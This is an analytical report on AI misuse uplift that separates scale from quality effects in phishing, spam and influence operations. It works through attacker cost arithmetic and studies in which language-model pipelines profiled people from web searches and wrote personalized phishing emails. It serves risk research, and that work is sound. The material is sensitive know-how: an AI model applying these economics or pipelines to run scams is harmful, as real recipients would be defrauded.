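# Scale and quality in AI misuse uplift: does AI produce more attempts or more successful ones?

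## What are the scale effect and the quality effect?

Misuse uplift is how much more harm people who intend harm do with AI than they would do without it. For example, a swindler who used to write every message by hand might now have a language model write them. If more people lose money as a result, it might be because the swindler is writing to more people, which is the scale effect, or because the messages are better and a larger share of recipients fall for them, which is the quality effect. Most real cases involve both, and the number of victims alone is not enough to work out how much each contributed.

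Researchers use the word "uplift" in more than one way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that it most often means a change in human capability or performance from access to AI. The guidelines avoid it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define "harmful capability uplift" as the gain in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A scammer who sends ten times as many messages of the same quality does more harm without becoming any better at deceiving people. A definition based on harm covers this scammer, which matters a lot for scams and propaganda.

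Any comparison needs a baseline, which is whatever the attacker would have used without AI, such as a generic template, a novice's own writing or an expert's work. An attempt is one try at one target, such as an email sent, a conversation opened or a person shown a message. The success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated outcome, such as a click, a payment or a changed opinion. The outcome has to be explicit because a campaign with a high click rate can still collect very little money.

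Much of the evidence on AI misuse concerns phishing. NIST, the US standards agency, defines phishing in its glossary as using a fraudulent email or website to get sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, while posing as a legitimate business or reputable person. In ordinary phishing, attackers send generic messages in bulk, whereas in spear phishing they use information about one person or a small group to write messages for them. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) describe the attacker's traditional choice as one between "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". They predict both effects in their title, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*.

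An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift what a public believes or discusses. Here too, researchers considered both effects early on. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) forecast that cheap text would bring in more propagandists and make campaigns larger. It listed separately the possibility that messages would become more credible and persuasive, especially when the propagandist knows little of the target's language or culture. Attention has since shifted from scale to quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research moving away from misleading content broadcast at scale and towards subtler manipulation, such as flattery and emotional exploitation.

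### The harm formula

The two effects have a place in a simple formula:

> expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success

"Expected" means averaged over good and bad luck. Scale is the total number of attempts, which is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker. Quality is the success rate. Harm per success, the average damage from one successful attempt, is part of neither scale nor quality.

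Risk analysts use much the same structure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per successful event, and they allow AI to raise one or more of these. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also split the attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI can affect the two differently. It can give more people an incentive to attack and let each attacker work faster.

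Research groups use different names for these effects. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise in attempts "volume uplift" and the rise in the probability of success "efficacy uplift", which match scale and quality well. The terms in Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) match less well. Its "throughput uplift" is an increase in the scale and speed of attacks, but its "capability uplift" covers both better skills and the larger number of actors whom those skills enable to attack. Under the formula, new attackers count towards scale because they add attempts, even if they could not have started without AI.

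Harm per success is kept separate from the success rate because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a gang switches from gift-card frauds that bring in $500 each to fake company invoices worth $50,000. Far fewer of the new attempts may succeed, and the total harm can still rise enormously. An analyst who folded the size of the loss into the success rate would wrongly conclude that the gang had become more convincing. AI might well cause such a shift, which is why Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider separately whether it changes things like the size of a ransom. In their central calculations for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues hold harm per success fixed, while letting AI raise the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attack, the probability of success. This is a modelling assumption, not evidence that losses per victim stay constant, and they call all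 their parameter values illustrative. Harm per success is even harder to measure for influence operations, because a changed opinion has no established monetary value.

### From 20 successes to 150

In an invented example of the split, ten scammers each send 100 messages from an old template and 2% of recipients pay, which makes 1,000 attempts and 20 successes. With AI, there are 25 scammers, each sends 200 messages, and 3% of recipients pay, which makes 5,000 attempts and 150 successes. Each victim loses $500 in both cases, so total harm rises from $10,000 to $75,000 with no change in harm per success.

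Two hypothetical cases help explain the 130 extra successes: the larger number of messages at the old success rate, and the old number of messages at the new rate.

| | 2% success rate | 3% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | 20 | 30 |
| 5,000 attempts | 100 | 150 |

More messages alone would have added 80 successes, and a better success rate alone would have added 10. The remaining 40 of the 130 added successes come from the 4,000 extra messages multiplied by the extra percentage point of success. These 40 victims received a message only because the mailing was larger, and paid only because the writing was better.

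In many ways, "80 from scale, 10 from quality, 40 from the two together" is the best answer available, because it leaves nothing out and needs no further assumptions. But it doesn't give a percentage split between scale and quality, so anyone who wants to say that AI misuse is "mostly scale", or to compare kinds of misuse, has to decide how to count the 40.

Changing one factor at a time and crediting each with whatever it adds gives a result that depends on the order, which the analyst chooses arbitrarily. If the number of messages rises first, scale is credited with 80 and quality with 50. If the success rate rises first, quality is credited with 10 and scale with 120. Quality's share is therefore either 38% or 8% on the same data. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, describe the same problem in a bank's credit-risk models and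 illustrate it with sales. A shop sells 10 units at $1 where the forecast was 16 units at $2, which leaves a gap of $22. Price accounts for $16 of the gap and volume for $6 in one order, but $10 and $12 in the other.

### Dividing the joint part

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Two factors have two possible orders, so scale gets the average of 80 and 120, which is 100, and quality gets the average of 10 and 50, which is 30. These are 77% and 23% of the 130 extra successes. With two factors, this is the same as splitting the joint 40 equally between scale and quality.

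*Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), an economics paper on the growth of services, uses the method because it is the only attribution that doesn't depend on the order in which the components change, treats them symmetrically, and adds up exactly to the total change. That is an advantage, but the symmetry is the analyst's choice. Examining the 40 victims would not show that 20 of them were due to scale.

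Log shares take another route, by way of multipliers. Attempts went up by a factor of 5 and the success rate by a factor of 1.5, so successes went up by a factor of 7.5. Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition:

> ln 5 + ln 1.5 = 1.61 + 0.41 = 2.01 = ln 7.5 (with rounding)

Dividing each part by the total gives 80% for scale and 20% for quality. No joint part remains, because the logarithms of the two factors add up to the total.

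A log share is also a Shapley value, calculated on the logarithm of total risk. Murray and colleagues use this calculation in their cyberattack models, where the credit each factor receives reduces to the logarithm of its own multiplier. The log share divides up the growth factor of 7.5, while the version that gives 100 and 30 divides up the 130 extra victims.

The two answers almost agree here (80% against 77% for scale), but only because of the numbers chosen. If attempts rose a hundredfold and the success rate doubled, log shares would give scale 87% and the division of extra victims would give it 75%. Nearly half of the extra harm in that case is joint, and the second method assigns half of the joint part to quality, which lowers scale's share.

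### What the percentages leave out

Log shares do not measure the size of an increase. A rise from 20 victims to 150 and a rise from 2 million to 15 million give the same shares, 80% and 20%.

Log shares also can't be calculated when a success rate is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so the ratio is infinite when a person could achieve nothing without AI. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning flag for a new capability, which seems sensible, but it has no usable log share. Mei and Lin replace the zeros in their loan data with a tiny positive number and suggest trying several values. This would not help much in the scam example, because the result depends heavily on the number chosen. If the template had fooled nobody, the quality share would be 68% with a stand-in success rate of 0.1% and 83% with one of 0.001%. The Shapley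 division of actual victims needs no stand-in, and in this case it gives 60 successes to scale and 90 to quality.

The Shapley value has a weakness, which is that its result depends on how many factors the analyst splits the formula into. The example so far has treated scale as one factor, which accounts for 100 of the extra successes. If the number of scammers (10 to 25) and the messages per scammer (100 to 200) count as separate factors, the Shapley value gives them 57.5 and 45 of the extra successes and leaves 27.5 for quality. Scale's total rises to 102.5, although the underlying numbers are the same. *Two Types of Tertiarization* warns that the sum of several channels' Shapley values is not the Shapley value of a merged channel. Log shares avoid this problem. The two parts of scale get 45% and 34%, which before rounding add up to the same 80% that scale gets as one factor.

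If one factor falls while successes rise, its share is negative. For example, if AI multiplied attempts by five but the success rate fell from 2% to 1.6%, successes would quadruple, and the log shares would be 116% for scale and minus 16% for quality. The negative share is correct and useful, but it will confuse readers who expect every share to be between 0% and 100%. Murray and colleagues instead divide each log change by the sum of the absolute log changes, so the sizes of the shares add up to 100% and a minus sign marks a factor that fell.

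The average success rate can fall even if no one's messages get worse. Suppose the ten original scammers now send 200 messages each and 3% of the recipients pay, for 60 successes. Fifteen less skilled newcomers also send 200 each, and 1% of their recipients pay, for 30 successes. Across all 5,000 messages the success rate is 1.8%, down from 2%. Using this average to separate the two effects would suggest that AI had made scams less convincing, even though the original scammers' success rate had risen by half. The average can also fall if attackers with messages to spare start writing to people who are harder to fool. The quality effect therefore refers to a higher success rate against the same targets, and newcomers are best counted separately.

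These methods divide the extra successes between scale and quality, but none of them explains what caused those successes. A higher success rate makes scamming more profitable, and Murray and colleagues point out that this might attract more attackers. The new attackers' messages would then count as scale, even though better quality attracted the attackers.

### Template or expert?

So far the baseline has been an old template with a 2% success rate, but without AI the scammers might instead have hired a skilled writer. With AI, they still send 5,000 messages at a 3% success rate, which makes 150 successes. If the writer finishes only 200 messages in the same time and 3% of the recipients pay, the baseline is 6 successes. AI then multiplies successes by 25, entirely through scale. If the writer fooled 6% of the recipients, the baseline would be 12 successes. The quality effect would be negative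 because AI would halve the success rate, but the number of victims would still rise from 12 to 150.

So two researchers can study the same AI-written emails and both be right when one reports that AI makes phishing more convincing and the other that it only makes phishing cheaper. Readers should check what each researcher compared the emails with before accepting either claim.

The right baseline depends on the attacker. Without AI, a teenager who could never afford a skilled writer would have used the template, while an intelligence service already has skilled writers on staff. Vaccaro and colleagues want the no-AI group in an experiment to have web search, documentation and their other usual tools, because taking these away would make unassisted people look weaker than they are and AI look more important. That rules out the comparison most favorable to AI but leaves many others.

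Murray and colleagues need a baseline for a whole population of attackers. They use a world in which any AI the attackers can get is too weak to solve even the easiest test task in their models, and they estimate the baseline mostly from statistics that predate attackers' wide use of AI. There may be no better method, but such a baseline becomes outdated. Defences change and people grow wary of old tricks, so a template's success rate from several years ago is only a guess at what the same template would achieve today.

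### Sent, read or answered?

What counts as an attempt can change the split between the scale and quality effects just as much. In the same example, without AI, recipients read 500 of the 1,000 messages, 50 reply and 20 pay. With AI, recipients read 3,000 of the 5,000 messages (perhaps because fewer land in the spam folder), 375 reply and 150 pay. The payment totals are the same as before, but an attempt could now mean a message sent, a message read or a reply.

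| Unit of attempt | Without AI | With AI | Scale multiplier | Quality multiplier | Log shares, scale and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 1,000 at 2% | 5,000 at 3% | 5 | 1.5 | 80% and 20% |
| Message read | 500 at 4% | 3,000 at 5% | 6 | 1.25 | 89% and 11% |
| Conversation begun | 50 at 40% | 375 at 40% | 7.5 | 1 | 100% and 0% |

The later in the process an analyst starts counting attempts, the more of AI's improvements count as scale rather than quality. Getting past the spam filter raises the success rate per message sent, but if an attempt is a message that gets read, it only adds attempts. In this example, AI contributes nothing once a conversation has begun, so an analyst who counts conversations as attempts finds no quality effect.

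In influence operations, whether AI has a scale effect or a quality effect also depends on what counts as an attempt. Goldstein and colleagues observed that investigators often discover campaigns by finding repeated text, and they expected language models to help propagandists by wording each post differently. Suppose this keeps posts online longer, so more people see them. The success rate per post then rises, which is a quality effect. But if an attempt is one person seeing a post, there are more attempts and people are no easier to persuade, which is a scale effect.

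The right unit depends on the question. Messages sent are closest to what the attacker pays for, so they suit questions about cost and volume. Conversations begun are closer to persuasion in the ordinary sense, so they suit the question of whether a machine is better than a person at persuading someone to hand over their savings. Multiplying one study's success rate per message read by another study's number of messages sent can overstate the number of successes. In the example, applying the 5% rate to all 5,000 messages sent would give 250 successes, when there were only 150.

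The split matters for choosing safeguards. Limiting these scammers to 1,000 messages would cut their successes from 150 to 30, while bringing the success rate back down to 2% would cut them to 100. If AI had instead produced the 150 successes from 1,000 messages, at a success rate of 15%, the message limit would have prevented none of them.

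## How do attackers trade the number of attempts against success per attempt?

In the example above, the number of messages and the success rate were given. Real attackers choose how many people to approach, which ones, and how much work to put into each, and they change these choices when their costs change.

### When is a target worth an attempt?

An attempt costs the attacker the same whether or not it works, but it brings in money only when it succeeds. On average it makes a profit if

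> success rate × gain > cost per attempt

The lowest success rate an attacker can accept is the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. If an attempt costs $5 and a success brings in $100, the attacker loses money on average by targeting anyone whose chance of falling for it is below 5%.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012) writes the same rule in terms of net gain. The chance of success times the net gain must exceed the chance of failure times the cost. Herley also works out when attacking everyone is profitable. If 1% of people would yield a profit and the rest nothing, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

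Now suppose a scammer could approach three groups of people, and each success brings in $100.

| Group | Success rate | Average gain per attempt | Worth trying at $5? | Worth trying at $0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 10% | $10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 people | 2% | $2 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 people | 0.2% | $0.20 | No | Yes |

At $5 per attempt, the scammer tries only the first group and succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a success rate of 10%. At $0.10 per attempt, everyone is worth trying, and the scammer succeeds in 50 of 11,100 attempts, a success rate of 0.45%. The scammer's profit rises from $500 to $3,890 with no change in how convincing the messages are.

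If AI also doubled the success rate in every group, there would be 100 successes from the same 11,100 attempts. The average success rate would be 0.9%, down from 10% before AI. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that AI had made scam messages worse, even though it had made them twice as effective in every group. Log shares calculated from the averages would be 205% for scale and minus 105% for quality. With the targets held fixed, the additional attempts multiply successes by five and better messages multiply them by two, so the log shares are 70% for scale and 30% for quality.

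An improvement in quality can also be mistaken for a pure scale effect. If each attempt costs $3, the scammer again starts with only the first group. When AI doubles the success rates, an attempt on the second group becomes worth $4, so the scammer tries 1,100 people instead of 100. Attempts rise elevenfold and the average success rate falls to 5.5%, even though AI's only direct effect was to raise the success rate within each group.

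So observed volumes and success rates mix what AI can do with what attackers choose to do with it.

The example also has diminishing returns to volume. When attempts became cheaper, the scammer made 111 times as many but got only five times as many successes, because the scammer had started with the most promising people. Herley's 2012 paper contains a smoother version, in which an attacker scores people by how promising they look. 90% of the time, a person who would pay scores higher than one who wouldn't. Suppose 1% of people would pay, a success brings in $10 and an attempt costs $1. On Herley's curve, the most profitable plan is to attack 1.6% of the population, and 21% of those attempts succeed. If the cost falls to $0.10, the best plan is to attack 19% of the population, and about 4% of attempts succeed. Attempts rise almost twelvefold, but successes rise only 2.4-fold.

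The rule describes averages, but some attackers can't afford a long run of failures. Herley considers an attack that costs $20 per try and works, on average, once in 1,000 tries. Making 1,000 tries costs $20,000 and has a 37% chance of producing no victims. Attackers with small budgets therefore stick to surer targets than the rule recommends. At $0.10 per try, the same run of failures would cost $100, so cheap attempts might matter most to the attackers with the least money.

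### One sale per 12 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provides the best early measurement of an attack in which each attempt costs very little. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to their own harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, Storm addressed 347.6 million of the altered emails for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 went on to the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million emails addressed. The copy took no money, but the 28 orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

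A million emails therefore brought in about $8 of sales, which the spammer would probably have had to share with the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues quote a retail price of a little under $80 to send that many, so anyone who rented the service would have lost a lot of money. The campaign kept going anyway, and their explanation is that Storm's operators ran it themselves and paid only to build and maintain the network. They estimate that the whole network generated around $7,000 of pharmacy sales a day.

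Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against using their rates elsewhere, and 28 sales is a tiny sample. The rate varied enormously even within Storm. Fake postcard emails, which asked people to download a program rather than spend about $100, succeeded once per 265,000 addresses. It seems safe to generalize only that a very low success rate can support a business if attempts are cheap enough.

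### What an hour of effort buys

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares this kind of campaign with careful, targeted attacks. The cost of what Herley calls a scalable attack hardly rises with the number of targets, while a non-scalable attack takes extra work for each one. If the pharmacy spammer just broke even, 350 million emails cost about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each target at minimum wage would reach 386 people for the same money.

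A higher success rate does little to make up for reaching so many fewer people. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and targeted ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many, but the bulk spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people as the targeted attacker.

Targeted attackers can make up for reaching fewer people by choosing richer victims. An attacker who reaches 10,000 times fewer people, but takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, needs a success rate only 10 times as high to take the same total. On Herley's account, most people never see most attacks because fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and the rest have too little to justify an hour of an attacker's time. Because targeted attackers chose richer victims, high success rates and high harm per success tended to go together before AI, which makes it hard to learn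 about either one from records of past attacks.

AI-written messages cost far less than an hour of work, but still too much for some scams. Herley calculates that personalizing the pharmacy emails would have paid off only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one, even if it made them 4.5 times as effective. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a spear-phishing email with a language model at $0.002 to $0.004, at least a hundred times that limit. For a scam that brings in $100 per victim, though, even $0.004 per email is worth paying if more than one recipient in 25,000 falls for it. If each email took an hour of minimum-wage work, about one in 14 would have to succeed. These figures leave out the cost of finding information about the target, sending the email and dealing with any reply, so the success rate needed to break even is higher.

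Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, expect the same change across cybercrime. They argue that attackers have had to choose between reaching many targets and tailoring attacks to a few, and that language models could let them do both. A tailored email to an ordinary person is a quality effect if it replaces a generic one, but an extra attempt if the attacker would otherwise have left that person alone.

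### Why a crude message can pay

Carlini and colleagues also point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. This is true when a failed attempt costs nothing further. In many scams, however, a failed attempt is expensive when the target answers but doesn't fall for the scam.

Herley's 2012 paper is about emails that promise a share of a stolen fortune. Sending them costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a laborious correspondence. Someone who replies and later backs out is a false positive, a target who looked promising but wasted the scammer's time. Perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, will send money, so false positives can easily wipe out the profit.

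This would explain why the emails are so ridiculous. Of those cataloged on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and 34% mentioned another West African country, although scammers who invent the rest of the story could surely invent a different location. Anyone who has heard of the scam deletes the email, and the few who answer are unusually likely to pay. Herley expects that a subtler email would attract more replies and more paying victims but make less money.

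Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A scammer sends a million emails, and each victim pays $500.

| | Crude email | Polished email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Victims who pay | 20 | 40 |
| Income | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | $8,000 | −$20,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $1 | $9,900 | $18,000 |

At $20 per conversation, a scammer who sends the polished email fools twice as many people but loses money. Scam compounds now use large numbers of workers to hold these conversations. If AI took over and the cost fell to $1, the polished email would become the better choice. The success rate per email sent would then double, even though the scammer could have written the polished email all along. The success rate per conversation would fall from 20% to 2%, because many more skeptical people would reply.

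A critic in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* raised a weakness in Herley's explanation. Herley counted how many emails mention Nigeria but had no data on how many of them work. Beginners may send most of the crude emails and earn almost nothing, while a few better-written ones make the money. The arithmetic of follow-up labour holds either way, but no one can tell from a crude email whether its sender wrote it that way deliberately or for lack of skill.

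### Equal effort or equal quality

To find out what AI itself contributes, a researcher has to hold the attackers' choices constant. Researchers can do this in two ways, both of which require the same kind of targets with and without AI.

A fixed-effort comparison measures how much more convincing AI makes an attempt, by comparing the success rates of attackers with and without AI who spend the same time or money per attempt. A fixed-quality comparison measures how much time or money AI saves per attempt, by comparing what attackers with and without AI spend to reach the same success rate.

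Suppose these are the success rates for phishing emails, again with invented numbers:

| Time per email | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 12% |

In the fixed-effort comparison, AI raises the success rate slightly at 30 minutes per email, from 10% to 12%, and tenfold at one minute, from 1% to 10%. In the fixed-quality comparison, at a success rate of 10%, AI cuts the time per email from 30 minutes to one. A researcher who gave human writers 30 minutes and AI users one minute would find a 10% success rate for both, and might report that AI makes no difference to phishing.

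The right amount of effort to assume in the comparison depends on the attacker. A bulk phisher would never spend 30 minutes on an email, but a spy who wants one particular password might spend a week. The comparisons also don't predict how many attempts attackers will make. Predicting that requires the targeting rule and an estimate of how many people there are at each level of gullibility. Herley argues that even attackers can learn those numbers only by trial and error.

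### What limits volume

Even if attempts were nearly free, attackers would face limits on volume that the targeting rule doesn't include. Some of these limits reduce the success rate as volume grows.

Spam filters lower the success rate of each attempt. In the Storm study, mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the pharmacy emails, and most of those probably never reached an inbox. Gmail let through fewer than one in 10,000 of the emails sent to the researchers' test accounts, and Hotmail let through none. Of the hijacked computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Those listed only after they began spamming were typically added about an hour and a half later. Spammers put effort into wording to get past filters. Cutwail, another spam network, sent 87.7 billion emails in less than four weeks in 2010, and Dark Reading reported that its operators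 gave customers a spam filter to test their messages on before sending them.

Attackers also contact the same people repeatedly. Only 61.5% of the addresses in Storm's pharmacy campaign were unique, so its 347.6 million emails went to about 214 million addresses. Different attackers' targets overlap too. If ten gangs contact the same 1,000 people, and only 20 of those people are gullible and have savings, the gangs share 20 potential victims rather than having 20 each. Multiplying one attacker's gain from AI by the number of attackers will therefore overestimate the total gain.

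The attacker then has to collect the money. Herley explains in a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves with stolen bank passwords therefore need money mules, people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business far more than the supply of passwords does. A gang with enough mules for 50 transfers gains nothing from AI that increases its supply of working passwords from 50 to 500. This limit is probably weaker for scams in which the victims themselves send money irreversibly.

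Herley assumes that internet attackers run a negligible risk of arrest and that costs are their main constraint. That was reasonable when costs were high, but even a small risk matters more as costs fall. Suppose each attempt adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of arrest, and the scammer would pay $100,000 to avoid being arrested. The risk adds $1 to the cost of every attempt. In the example with three groups, the AI-assisted scammer's cost per attempt rises from $0.10 to $1.10, and the 10,000 least promising people are no longer worth trying. Attempts fall from 11,100 to 1,100 and successes from 50 to 30. Even if the AI were free, the $1 risk would still make those 10,000 people not worth trying.

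## Does AI make phishing more successful or only cheaper?

The most widely quoted numbers on AI phishing come from a small experiment in late 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, counting each email to one person as an attempt and each click on the link as a success. They compared AI with both a generic spam email and a human expert's email, and whether AI made phishing more successful depends on which comparison is used.

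### 101 people and four kinds of email

The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, and offered them a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and main field, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

The control group got an ordinary spam email. Some email programs blocked early versions, so the researchers toned down the wording until every program they tested let it through. Everyone in the second group got the same email, which human experts had written using published guidelines on persuasion. It invited students to apply by a deadline to join interdisciplinary research projects at a university lab.

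AI produced the third group's emails without human help. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each participant, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. One email praised the target's recent paper and offered a collaboration on a closely related topic. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The same program produced the fourth group's emails, but two of the researchers could correct them before they were sent. They changed the text of 48% of these emails, mostly by only one or a few words.

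| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human expert | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| AI | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| AI with human edits | 25 | 14 | 56% |

(The paper gives the click rates to one decimal place, and these are the head counts that fit them.)

Each AI email cost about four cents. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, they spent about 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing each email.

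*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, is the journal version of the study, published in February 2026. It has the same 101 participants and the same four click rates, so it adds no new evidence about click rates.

### 64% scale or 100% scale?

Heiding and colleagues also modeled how much a phisher would earn per hour with each kind of email. The model's inputs are enough to calculate log shares, which divide the total multiplier between scale and quality.

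| | Generic spam | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per email | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| Emails per hour | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| Click rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Clicks per hour | 0.46 | 1.1 | 32 |

A phisher who switches from generic spam to AI sends 15 times as many emails per hour, and each is 4.7 times as likely to get a click. Clicks per hour therefore rise 70-fold. Measured in logarithms, scale accounts for 64% of that increase and quality for 36%. A phisher who switches from expert emails to AI sends 30 times as many per hour at about the same click rate, so scale accounts for about 100% of the increase in clicks.

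Only the baseline differs between the two calculations. The AI emails were much better than spam and about as good as the expert's email.

These percentages are imprecise because only three people clicked the generic email. The 95% interval for AI's advantage over that email runs from about 1.5 to 14 times, so scale's share could be anywhere from 50% to 87%, even if every other input is right.

The tie between AI and the expert is just as uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in click rates is about plus or minus 28 percentage points, so the AI emails could have been far better or far worse than the expert's. This uncertainty changes the 100% figure fairly little, because a 30-fold increase in volume is so large. If the AI emails were really 1.7 times as effective as the expert's, near the top of the interval, scale would still account for 87%. But the result therefore depends almost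 entirely on the 30-fold increase, which the researchers assumed for the model and did not observe in the experiment.

### Did the expert email take 30 minutes?

The expert email went to 24 people. If it took 30 minutes to write, that was 1.25 minutes per person, or 48 emails per hour, compared with 60 for AI. AI would then raise clicks per hour by about a quarter, compared with a 30-fold increase in the model. Scale would still account for about 100% of the increase in log terms, but the increase itself would be small.

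Heiding and colleagues answer that a shared email worked only because everyone in the group studied or worked at a university, and that a large and varied audience would need many different emails. This seems right, but the 54% click rate also comes from the shared email. The model therefore combines the click rate of an email written once for everybody with the cost of writing to each person separately. Nobody in the experiment received an email that a human had spent half an hour tailoring to them, and such emails might have had a click rate above 54%.

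The assumption that each generic email takes 15 minutes is even harder to defend, since spammers don't rewrite generic emails for each recipient. If neither the spam nor the AI emails took any human time, the remaining costs in the model would be one cent per email for fresh web domains, which phishers need because spam filters learn to block overused ones, and four cents per email for the AI. A click would then cost 8.7 cents with generic spam and 9.3 cents with AI. A spammer with an endless supply of addresses would gain nothing from AI, but one with a fixed list would get 4.7 times as many clicks, entirely through quality. The 64% for scale therefore comes largely from an assumption about how long spam takes to write.

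The experiment also varied both who wrote the email and how personalized it was. The AI emails used details such as a person's projects, interests and collaborators, while the expert's email relied only on the fact that the reader was at a university. When participants explained their decisions, about 40% of those in the AI groups said personalization had made them trust the email, against about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. The AI may have written as well as the expert, or it may have written worse and made up for it by using more information about the reader. Either would be useful to a criminal, because the AI also did the research, but the experiment didn't test how well an expert would do with the same information.

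Some features of the experiment favored the generic email. The researchers had rewritten it to get past filters that would have stopped the original, and it mentioned a research seminar, which suited a university audience, so AI's advantage over spam might be larger in a real campaign. But the participants had signed up to receive emails related to their field, which probably made them more willing to click on the expert and AI emails. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so many of the others may never have opened the email.

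### From clicks to profit

The experiment did not measure what happens after a click. To model profit, Heiding and colleagues used typical rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers (0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%) and assumed that each successful phish brings in $136. They acknowledge that the rates may differ for crime.

These assumptions don't affect the log shares if they are the same for every kind of email, but they may not be. Herley's explanation of crude scam emails suggests that people who click on obvious spam are unusually gullible, and so more likely to hand over a password or money. In that case, AI's advantage in successful thefts would be smaller than its advantage in clicks.

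According to the paper's abstract, AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The model covers six scenarios, which combine American or Russian wages with a low, medium or high share of clicks that lead to money. In five of them, an expert earns less from phishing than from an ordinary job, so there is no meaningful ratio between the AI user's profit and the expert's. In the sixth, with Russian wages and the highest share, the expert earns about $6 an hour above the wage and the AI user about $339, or 55 times as much. The "50 times" figure presumably comes from this scenario.

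A phisher can earn $339 an hour only by finding 60 new people every hour who are as easy to fool as the last 60. On the same figures, the profit per person contacted is about $3 for the expert and $5.60 for AI, which is less than double. A gang that wants to rob the employees of one company would care about the profit per person. It would also have to build the AI tool, which the researchers estimate would cost $16,120. At Russian wages and the medium rate, the gang would need to email about 10,200 people to recover this cost.

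### Where "4.5 times" comes from

Microsoft, which sells security products, repeated these results in its *Digital Defense Report* (2025). The report says that AI-automated phishing emails had a 54% click rate compared with 12% for standard attempts, "a 4.5x increase", and also includes the 50-fold rise in profitability. The passage's footnote cites the preprint by Heiding and colleagues, so these figures are not separate evidence.

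The source is much harder to see in Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2026), an infographic based on the same report. It gives the 54% click rate and the 4.5 times figure without a citation, and an endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's incident response team unless otherwise stated. It also mentions that Microsoft processes 100 trillion security signals a day. A reader would naturally assume the click rates came from those signals, when they came from 17 clicks by 52 people at universities.

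The press then attributed the number to Microsoft. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* presents it alongside other findings from the Microsoft report. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* adds an error, because its full headline compares AI phishing with "human ones", when the human expert's email got the same 54% and the 12% was for toned-down spam. All of these reports of the number come from one experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence on AI phishing.

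### A trial on 7,741 university employees

A much larger trial comes closer to separating the effect of who wrote the email from the effect of personalizing it. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff fake phishing emails as training. They searched the web for the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Freely available language models, running on the researchers' own computers, turned the search results into profiles and the profiles into emails, at a cost of about three cents per email.

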